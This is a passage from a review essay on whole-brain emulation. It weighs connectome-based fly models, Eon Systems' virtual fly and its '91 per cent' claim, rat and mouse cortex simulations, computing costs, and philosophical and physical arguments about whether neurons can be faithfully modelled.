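| Do ten types of neuron respond to sugar? | Already published | 10 of 10 |
| Can each of these types make the proboscis extend? | Already published | 8 of 10 |
| Are five of them necessary for the response to sugar? | Already published | 3 of 5 |
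| Which of 106 cell types make the proboscis extend? | New | 101 of 106 |
| Are six types necessary for the response to water? | New | 5 of 6 |
| Are five other types unnecessary for it? | New | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. This figure depends heavily on the screen of 106 cell types. Only 14 of those types made the proboscis extend, so a model that always predicted no effect would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Shiu's model did better, correctly predicting extension for 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicting it for only one other type. Without the screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

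The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although researchers had thought they attracted flies to mild salt. When the team activated these neurons with light, flies were less likely to extend the proboscis in response to weak sugar. Strong sugar overcame the effect, as the model had also predicted.

In another test, two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae had 103 and 78 synapses, respectively, onto the same grooming neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. Direct synapse counts alone would not have predicted this difference, because inhibition from other neurons also affects the grooming neuron's response.

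The wiring mattered much more than the exact strength of a synapse. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all of them in the original. Lowering W by 30 per cent reduced accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and raising it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy to 88 per cent. In both cases they adjusted the sensory input to compensate. The model is therefore robust to these changes in W, but the tests can't show whether 0.275 millivolts is the right value for any particular synapse.

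The same is true of the neurons. A fly's brain contains cells of very different shapes, and some don't spike, yet a model made of identical spiking units passed most of the tests. Many of the tests checked only whether MN9 would fire at all, and the team doesn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

Two of the model's failures suggest what it is missing. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also wrongly predicted that a neuron called Usnea is not necessary for feeding. When researchers disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, the flies responded as if Usnea had been silenced. The model does not include neuropeptides,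 so better synapse counts would probably not correct this error.

### Training the fly's visual system on a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. Another approach is to let the properties vary and find values that make the network do what the real circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

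Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. To build it, they combined maps of small regions and repeated the pattern across the eye. Many neurons in this system don't spike, so the voltage of neuron i follows a graded equation:

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + light input + Σ α s N_ij max(V_j, 0)

N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, s is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of one synapse. All neurons of one type share τ and V_rest, and all connections between the same two types share α. This leaves 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million for a network without a wiring diagram.

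Lappalainen and colleagues fitted these values without recordings of neurons. They gave the network video clips and used gradient descent to improve its estimates of how each part of the image was moving. A second network computed each estimate from the model neurons' activity at that moment alone, so the model neurons had to do the comparison of successive images needed to detect motion.

They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types known to prefer either increases or decreases in light, the typical prediction of these ten versions was correct. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still predicted the preferences for light and dark well, but not the responses to motion.

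The 50 versions had the same wiring and the same task, but they didn't all work the same way. In one group, the T4 subtype T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In a second group it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only about 0.4 per cent higher in the group with the wrong direction. Performance on the task is therefore a useful but weak guide to what individual neurons do.

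The fitted parameters also varied between versions. The comparison with earlier studies tested what the cells respond to, so it doesn't show that the model's time constants or synaptic strengths match those of living cells. The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and almost every neuron is a single compartment. It predicts that several other cell types may respond to motion, which experimenters can test.

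### The embodied fly and its "91 per cent"

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the wiring, synapse counts, the signs of the connections, and integrate-and-fire neurons. Andregg took this as evidence that the wiring contains much of the necessary information and that the neuron model matters less.

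The announcement doesn't describe any test of the virtual fly that could have produced this number. The number almost certainly comes from Shiu's model, which had no body, because it matches that model's share of correct predictions and Shiu works at Eon. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Human Progress repeats a related claim that Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure probably comes from the screen of cell types, since 101 out of 106 is 95 per cent.

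Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes a loop that connects Shiu's brain model to an existing 87-joint model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of its output neurons send commands to the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, which activate the neurons that trigger grooming. Two types of neuron control steering, and another controls forward speed.

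A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, where other circuits convert them into leg movements. The virtual fly instead uses separate controllers, which Eon's engineers trained to imitate walking flies. The engineers also set by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The virtual brain receives input from Lappalainen's visual model, but Eon calls this input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects the fly's behaviour.

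Eon Systems compares the commands to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but if the system carrying out the commands already produces smooth movement, that smoothness reveals little about the model sending them. Eon itself says the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

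Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues gave a virtual fly the wiring of a worm. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model, thinks a random network connected to the body as in Eon's fly might also produce walking. Shiu accepted that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

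Eon says it chose its connections between brain and body by hand, while Brunton's team trained theirs, so the two experiments aren't exact parallels. In both, though, the walking depends on a trained component outside the brain model. A useful control is to swap in a different wiring diagram and repeat the test. Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller and trained it to move a virtual body in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). This controller performed better than controllers with rewired or random connections. The result suggests that the fly's wiring helps a network learn to move, but training can give the network's units properties that no fly neuron has.

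### A map with the nerve cord

Part of Eon's difficulty was that FlyWire covers only the brain, while the motor neurons that control the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, *Cell* published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives its size as 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections. Only 40.1 per cent of the connections have a proofread neuron on both sides.

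A separate map of a fly's brain and nerve cord had appeared in *Nature* that June. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map shows many local circuits working together, which challenges the idea that one centre controls behaviour. If so, a model that sends a few commands from the brain to artificial controllers leaves out much of what controls a fly's movement.

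After the male map's release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of those with available source code did not connect sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator said it had been trained too closely on one song and couldn't play others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, or changed the connection strengths during training. Mineault argues that "the connectome is beside the point" in such cases.

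This criticism applies to the demonstrations rather than the map. Because the map includes the nerve cord, a modeller can now follow the wiring from the brain to the motor neurons without inventing the connections in between. But as Mineault also points out, the map still omits the kinds of synaptic and electrical parameters that OpenWorm lacked.

### Why wiring doesn't determine activity

A network of two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that each receives an input of 10 and inhibits the other by an amount equal to its own firing rate. Their rates, r₁ and r₂, settle at values that satisfy:

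r₁ = G × (10 − r₂),  r₂ = G × (10 − r₁)

Rates cannot fall below zero. G is the gain, or how strongly a neuron responds to its total input. If G is 0.5, both neurons settle at a rate of about 3.3. If G is 2, the balance between them is unstable, and a tiny initial difference grows until one neuron fires at 20 and silences the other. The wiring is identical in both cases, so a modeller could not predict which will happen from a wiring diagram alone.

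Recording one neuron solves this particular problem. If its rate is 3.3, the other neuron's rate is also 3.3. If its rate is 20, the other is silent, and if it is silent, the other fires at 20.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) studied whether this also works in larger networks. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar built several "teacher" networks to stand in for a brain. For each teacher, they gave a "student" network the same wiring, but not the gains and other properties of the teacher's neurons. They then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked how well it predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from a fly larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult fly's internal compass.

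Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns combine to produce it) rather than the number of neurons. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of five patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can reveal how much of each pattern is present. A network of 10,000 neurons with five patterns would need about as many recordings. Without the wiring diagram, the student model could not predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory can also be used to identify the most useful neurons to record.

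For example, in Lappalainen's visual models, the versions in which T4c correctly preferred upward motion also had the correct responses in Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that send signals to T4c. Measuring T4c alone would therefore have ruled out the versions with the wrong responses in all three cell types.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a brain too large to record completely. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested their method on artificial teacher networks, and their student networks used the same kind of equations as the teachers. A living fly also has neuropeptides and gap junctions, and recording more neurons would not make up for leaving these out of the model's equations.

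The number of patterns may also be large in a whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed a simplified model of the fly's brain and found that small, largely independent groups of neurons described its activity best. Stimulating one group had little effect on the others. If real fly brains work this way, researchers would need recordings from every group, because recordings from one would reveal little about the rest. The study proposes combining the wiring with experiments that stimulate neurons to measure how strongly they affect one another.

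### Reconstructing mammalian cortex

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a mammal's brain, so modellers of mammalian cortex must estimate most of the connections. The best-known attempt comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues described a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model neurons had compartments and ion channels, and the synapses used a version of the Tsodyks-Markram model with random release.

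The team had traced about 1,000 real neurons and recorded the electrical behaviour of many more. It fitted the channel densities of its model cells to those recordings. A program placed the synapses by positioning the cells in a block of virtual tissue, finding where their branches came close together, and removing contacts until their numbers matched measurements. The team had data on only a few types of connection and used general rules to estimate the rest.

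The researchers then compared the network's activity with experiments they had not used to build it. How synchronised the activity was depended on the calcium concentration, as in living tissue. Some neurons also followed the activity of the population closely while others fired more independently, as had been observed in living animals. These are real tests, but they concern general features of the network, which many different combinations of cells and connections could produce.

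Critics objected partly to the rules for placing synapses. Earlier in 2015, Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues had mapped a tiny volume of mouse cortex with an electron microscope and found that closeness alone did not predict whether two branches formed a synapse. Blue Brain's program used more than closeness, but it could still match the average number of synapses while connecting the wrong cells. Other critics pointed out that the simulated tissue had no body and no task, so it was hard to say what a correct result would be.

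Much of the hostility was toward a related project, the Human Brain Project, for which Markram had secured about one billion euros in European funding in 2013 with a promise to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and its narrow approach. According to Asterisk, researchers widely considered the goal unrealistic even then. The project's failure to simulate the human brain is a reason to distrust such promises, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of the 2015 rat model.

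Ten years later, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators ran a far larger model on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to an article for the institute (Dueweke, 2025), the model covers the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and calculates the voltage in many compartments of each cell. The data came from the institute's collections of recorded cells and its maps of connections between regions. No synapse-by-synapse map of the whole mouse cortex exists, so the team had to estimate most individual connections.

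The simulation showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, and Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, called it "a technical milestone". Dueweke's article says that the model simulated the cortex at rest, but does not report a comparison with new recordings from mice. The article suggests using the model to study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, which would first require evidence that the model responds to damage as a mouse's cortex does.

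In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute built two versions of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same connections. One used neurons with dendrites and ion channels, and the other used point neurons. After the team tuned the synaptic strengths, both versions had broadly similar firing rates and preferences for moving patterns. Matching those measurements therefore can't show that a model reproduces dendrites or channels correctly. Comparing how the model and real neurons respond to blocking a channel or stimulating individual branches could show this.

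### The computing cost of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model mouse neuron, either a point neuron or one with five compartments, needs 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They estimate that a model of the whole mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory.

One modern graphics processor can do that many calculations, but the largest they mention has 288 gigabytes of memory. The model would need about four to seven of them, and they would have to exchange spikes constantly. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the connections between processors the main hardware limits for mammalian brains, ahead of calculating speed. A model of a fly brain fits on one processor, and Shiu's model took only about five minutes to simulate one second on a single thread of an ordinary computer.

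These figures are much lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹¹ operations per second for a neuron with compartments, mainly because they are for neurons with five compartments, while a detailed model such as Hay's has hundreds. The lower estimate shows that computers can run a simple model of a mouse brain, but not that five compartments are enough to copy a mouse neuron.

The memory estimate also allows little detail about each synapse. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse cortex contains about 523 million synapses and 120,000 neurons, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. If all the memory were used for synapses, each would get about three to seven bytes, enough for a compact record of its strength and which cell it contacts. Storing the two variables of the Tsodyks-Markram model separately for every synapse, at four bytes each, would more than double the total.

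## Arguments that no model of a neuron can be faithful

Computers can now run simple models of millions of neurons, but some critics doubt that any model could faithfully copy a neuron, however fast the computer. They make four different claims, which people often confuse: that too many details matter, that nobody can measure those details, that neurons do something no computer can compute, and that nothing made of other materials could do a neuron's job. Too much detail or too little data might only delay emulation, but either of the last two claims, if true, would make it impossible.

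### How many details matter

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made the argument from detail in a 2015 *New York Times* essay, excerpted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015). He points out that axons differ in speed and reliability, and that a dendrite's response depends on its molecules as well as its shape. All these parts keep changing as the animal learns and as the brain keeps itself stable. A wiring diagram might give a connection's average strength, but not its strength at a particular moment. Miller suspects that a copy of a brain might need the molecular state of every synapse and dendrite.

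Even so, he sees nothing in principle to stop someone from making such a copy one day. *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015) quotes his estimate that it might take "thousands or even millions of years", and adds that other neuroscientists think a century or two might be enough. No measurement supports either estimate.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015) replies to Miller point by point. The foundation promotes preserving brains for later emulation, so it has an interest in the outcome. It sees no reason why future models could not include anything on Miller's list that turns out to matter. This is fair, because modellers already have equations for most of the list, including dendrites, short-term changes at synapses and some kinds of learning. But having the equations does not show how many of them a faithful copy needs.

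A long list of processes doesn't rule out a faithful model. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* lists electric fields, movements of the cell's internal skeleton, possible quantum effects and extremely faint light. Each may well occur in neurons, but a model can leave out any that don't change the signals the cell sends.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used this as a filter. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and asked which processes a model would need in order to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He estimated the cost of synaptic signals as follows:

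- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second.
- Each arriving spike takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to model. At the low end, the model simply adds the synapse's strength to the membrane potential. The high end leaves room for changing conductances and complicated random release.
- The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

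He estimated the same range for deciding when neurons fire, and thought that learning and slower chemical signals would probably not raise it. He guessed that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

Carlsmith gives a reason, which he credits to Dario Amodei, to expect that including dendrites would not raise the estimate much. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. If each addition takes one operation and the function takes ten, the total is 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, with the function applied to each branch's sum and again to the total of the ten results, the neuron needs 1,120 operations, only 11 per cent more. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot apply the function more times than there are inputs, so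 the number of operations can rise at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if inputs are rare and the model has to update every branch each millisecond regardless. Carlsmith accepts that 100 or 1,000 branches could then multiply the number of operations by a similar factor.

Some of Carlsmith's experts offered a simpler argument, that a neuron receives and sends so little information that the relation between the two must be simple. Carlsmith answers with an example from cryptography. The number RSA-240 takes only about 800 bits to write down, but finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 900 years. Getting a small output from a small input can therefore take a lot of computation, although nobody has a reason to think that neurons do anything like factoring.

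The experts disagreed, partly because they started from different assumptions. Some started with a simple model that had worked and wanted a reason to add anything, while others started with the full biology and wanted a reason to leave anything out. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, would be adequate, while Erik De Schutter thought that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis. Carlsmith did not choose a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that it leaned towards low estimates. He also points out that we should not expect neurons to be complicated just because we cannot rule it out.

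Carlsmith's estimate is for a machine that can do the brain's tasks, which is a weaker goal than emulation. He compares this to building a brick bridge across the same river as a steel one, which requires knowing how many bricks are enough, not how to copy the steel. One of his example tasks is writing software from a description in English, which language models now do without copying any neuron. *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* makes the same distinction and argues that people may find a substitute for a whole brain that is simpler than any good substitute for a brain cell. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second is a thousandth of what Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a brain of simple spiking neurons, but a machine that met his standard would not need to reproduce the original brain's cells or any of its memories.

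Steven Byrnes (steve2152) adds that nobody can discover a transistor's function by studying it alone, because that function depends on the chip. The same is true of a neuron. Much of its detail may be unnecessary, but a modeller cannot learn from experiments on single cells which details to leave out. Eve Marder similarly told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and that nobody knows this for most of the brain.

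Cochlear implants show how much the choice of function matters. They stimulate the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, whereas a healthy inner ear uses roughly 3,500 sensory cells. Many users understand speech well in a quiet room, but music often sounds poor to them. An engineer who tested only speech might conclude that the missing detail was unnecessary.

### What nobody can measure

Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, put more weight on missing measurements. After decades of work, neuroscientists still do not completely understand the crab's 30-neuron stomach ganglion or the worm's nervous system, two of the best-studied circuits in biology. Stiefel and Brooks attribute this mainly to parameters that vary between animals and change over time. A mammal's brain has far more neurons and will be much harder to understand.

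Even a single neuron is very hard to measure fully. If measuring the strength of one synapse took an hour, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would take nearly 14 months of continuous work. A slice of brain usually stays healthy for only some hours, and the synapses would change during the measurements, so a modeller has to estimate most of the values. Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* quotes Marder's warning that a model built this way will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

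Ken Hayworth, the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, offers the best reply. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he answers a critic who had cited the lack of a digital worm. Hayworth agrees that the worm is hard to simulate because nobody knows enough about how its types of neuron and synapse work. But he argues that researchers could learn this from many other worms, over decades if necessary. To simulate a particular worm, they would then need to measure only what makes it different from the others, and its structure might reveal that.

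This plan greatly reduces the number of measurements, but it works only if structure reveals the differences. The evidence is mixed. Synapse size predicted strength well in the mouse cortex, but some normal-looking synapses in the hippocampus released no detectable transmitter. In crabs, a given conductance can be several times larger in one animal's neuron than in the same type of neuron in another animal, and a wiring diagram does not show this difference.

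*We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) also argues that the chemicals used to fix tissue for microscopy destroy information about its proteins and ions. The Brain Preservation Foundation replies that aldehydes, the usual fixatives, lock molecules in place within minutes. Aldehydes do bind many proteins in place, but they don't preserve the voltage across the membrane or the concentrations of free ions. Losing the voltages may not matter much for memory, since people keep their memories after deep cooling has stopped their brain activity, but losing the chemical state of a protein that maintains a synapse could matter a great deal.

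Claims about what nobody can measure also become outdated quickly. According to Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain*, Miller wrote that the best wiring diagram of mammalian brain tissue in 2015 covered about 1,700 synapses. Within ten years, researchers had mapped a piece of mouse cortex with about 523 million, some 300,000 times as many. Measurements of how cells work have improved far more slowly. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist who builds detailed neuron models, told Carlsmith that the technology for taking the measurements these models need had improved very little in 20 years. Miller was too pessimistic about wiring, but the shortage of other data that worries Stiefel and Brooks remains.

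### Copying something without understanding it

Stiefel and Brooks also object that attempts to simulate whole mammalian brains usually lack a clear hypothesis. Scientific American had earlier criticised the Blue Brain Project for having no well-defined criterion of success. *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain* argues that removing the parts of such a detailed model one at a time is unlikely to increase anyone's understanding, because complex behaviour probably comes from many parts interacting. These are good reasons to doubt that a simulation will explain the brain, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could copy one, because a copy has to pass a test rather than confirm a theory.

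A 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording shows the difference. They used the methods of neuroscience to study the 6502, a microprocessor that ran early home computers and game consoles. They worked with a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so they could observe and change any part of it. The "behaviours" they studied were the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

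Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect on any game and 1,560 stopped all three. The rest affected only one or two games. Each of those transistors performs a tiny step that the affected games happen to need, but a researcher might have concluded that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also analysed the wiring, the activity of individual transistors and the rhythms of whole regions. They found patterns, but nothing that explained how the processor organises its work.

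Yet the simulation successfully copied the chip and could run the games. Its builders had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its connections and treated each transistor as a switch. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's argument that someone who knows a system's parts and connections can copy it without understanding the whole.

A neuron is a harder case, because engineers designed the transistors to act as nearly identical switches, while ion channels and synapses did not evolve to be easy to model. The study also shows that simplifying is risky. Nearly 45 per cent of the transistors seemed unnecessary for running three games, but a copy without them might well fail to run a fourth. A modeller takes the same risk by leaving out a potassium current because blocking it made no difference at one temperature.

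Stiefel and Brooks also object that a nervous system has many levels, from molecules to whole circuits, and that each needs its own methods and kinds of model. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) see this as a reason to build simulations at several levels of detail, because such simulations could connect what happens in neurons to what happens in larger systems. Whether one level can be modelled without those below it depends on scale separation, which researchers have to test for each process.

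### Could neurons do something uncomputable?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer could reproduce human understanding. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It implies that for any consistent program that proves statements of ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the program cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's understanding cannot come from any such program. He concludes that if the brain produces that understanding, something in the brain must be uncomputable.

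Critics such as the philosopher Hilary Putnam have pointed out that a mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the program is consistent. Nobody could know this about a program as large as a complete description of a brain, and human mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a mathematician's brain follows a program whose consistency the mathematician cannot check.

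Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer can reproduce. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it takes place in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support the cell and serve as tracks for transport. In their theory, the tubes' proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several arrangements at once. The superposition ends by itself after a time of roughly:

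τ = ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E is a gravitational energy that depends on how far the mass is displaced between the arrangements. Penrose suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. To match a common brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, τ would have to be about 25 milliseconds.

Contact with the surroundings normally destroys a superposition long before that, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions and electrical forces from nearby ions would destroy a superposition in a microtubule in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, more than 100 billion times too soon. For a whole neuron that was both firing and not firing, he got about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

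Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed much larger separations between the arrangements than their theory requires. They calculated a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules could extend this time to 10 to 100 milliseconds, but nobody has shown that this happens in a living neuron.

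Later experiments offer some support to both sides. In 2024 Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, in microtubules at room temperature. This shows that some quantum effects survive in warm protein, but superradiance there ends within billionths of a second. In the same year, Michael Wiest's group found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules, but it could do so by ordinary chemistry, without any long-lasting quantum state.

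Physicists in an underground laboratory in Italy looked for faint radiation that one simple version of the collapse theory predicts, and did not find it. A 2022 analysis concluded that the corresponding version of the Penrose-Hameroff theory is highly implausible. Versions in which collapse produces no radiation are still possible.

Even a long-lived quantum state would not make a neuron uncomputable. An ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, though the computation required soon becomes enormous. Describing 50 two-state particles can take about 10¹⁵ numbers, and describing 300 can take about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid much of that computation. Only Penrose's further proposal, new physics with uncomputable outcomes, would in principle prevent a program from emulating a neuron, and no experiment supports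 it. The spikes that neuron models fail to predict aren't evidence for it either. In experiments by Mensi and colleagues, adding a voltage-dependent threshold to the model removed much of the error.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). They argue that the brain combines spikes, which are roughly digital, with continuously varying electromagnetic fields. The fields influence the neurons that create them, and Nicolelis and Cicurel believe that a digital computer could not calculate a solution to the resulting equations.

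Neurons do interact through electric fields, but it doesn't follow that no model of them can be faithful. Many equations can't be solved exactly with a formula, including those of Hodgkin and Huxley, who calculated their solutions in small steps. Computers do the same for electric fields between neurons. Computers also have to round continuous quantities, but neurons are too noisy to make use of unlimited precision. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the membrane potential carries at most about seven bits of usable information, while computers routinely use 32 bits to store a number. Seven bits can distinguish 128 levels, each about 0.8 millivolts wide if they cover a range of 100 millivolts.

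### Noise and exact prediction

Rounding could still matter if tiny errors grow. In 2010 Michael London, Peter Latham and colleagues studied this in anaesthetised rats by recording from the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it contacts. If it contacts 1,500 neurons, each has only about a 2 per cent chance of firing an additional spike.

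If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, 784 spikes would change after the next step, and about 17 million after five steps. In real brains, inhibition prevents this growth, but the change still affects which neurons fire and when. Carlsmith describes a similar result from a large simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, in which changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the pattern of firing within half a second.

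No emulation could therefore match every spike in a particular cortex for long, but neither could a second living brain that started in almost exactly the same state. The result also gives little reason to doubt that a single neuron can be modelled when its input is known. Mainen and Sejnowski found that cortical neurons given the same fluctuating current repeatedly can reproduce their spike times to within a millisecond. Much of the unpredictability that London and colleagues describe comes from the thousands of other cells that supply a neuron's input.

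London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts in ways that carry no information about the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact time of a spike is too easily disturbed. If so, a model could get many individual spikes wrong and still reproduce an animal's typical behaviour.

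This conclusion has limits. It comes from one region of the cortex under anaesthesia, and Carlsmith notes that some sensory systems, such as the barn owl's hearing, use spikes with millisecond precision or better. He also cites the objection that variation between trials may reflect unrecorded changes in the animal's state rather than noise. A few spikes in one cell can also sometimes affect behaviour. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed that rats could learn to report stimulation of a single neuron in the cortex, although they succeeded only slightly more often than chance.

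A faithful model of a noisy neuron must still get the probabilities right. Suppose a living neuron responds to a touch 80 per cent of the time and its model 60 per cent. Nobody could tell them apart from one trial, because either might fire or stay silent. After 100 trials of each, the difference would be about three times as large as chance normally produces. Testing typical behaviour therefore takes many repetitions, and the experimenter has to choose which statistics to compare. The neuron and its model might have the same average firing rate but differ in how often they fire in bursts.

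### Does a neuron's job depend on its material?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes the view that one kind of mental state, such as pain, can occur in many kinds of physical system. Anyone who hopes to put a mind in a computer relies on this view. In a well-known argument for it, chips replace a brain's neurons one by one, and each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron did. Since the chips send the same signals as the neurons, the person goes on talking and acting as before.

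David Chalmers used this scenario in 1995 to argue that the person would also stay conscious. If a brain made entirely of chips had no experience, then the experience would either vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade as the replacement went on. If it faded, the person might at the halfway point see a faint pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. He then imagined a switch between a neural circuit and a silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colours the person saw without the person noticing.

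This argument is about consciousness, and its premise is that the chips copy the neurons perfectly, so it is not evidence that anyone could build such a chip. Zenon Pylyshyn had described a similar replacement in 1980. He thought the person would keep talking, but that the words would eventually stop meaning anything.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) questions the assumption about chips, arguing that evolution has mixed the brain's signalling with the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. For example, ATP powers the pumps in a neuron's membrane, but cells also release it as a signal. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and affects neighbouring cells. A neuron's inputs also change the neuron itself, and Cao counts these internal changes as outputs because they alter its later responses. A chip that did all of this would have to release and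 detect the same chemicals, at the right speed and in the right places, which would make it very much like a neuron.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a related argument in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). Molecules inside a living cell are in constant random motion, and much of what the cell does helps keep it going. A computer can represent these activities without carrying them out. In 2022 Paul Thagard argued that minds depend on what they are made of, because processing information always takes energy and the amount depends on the material.

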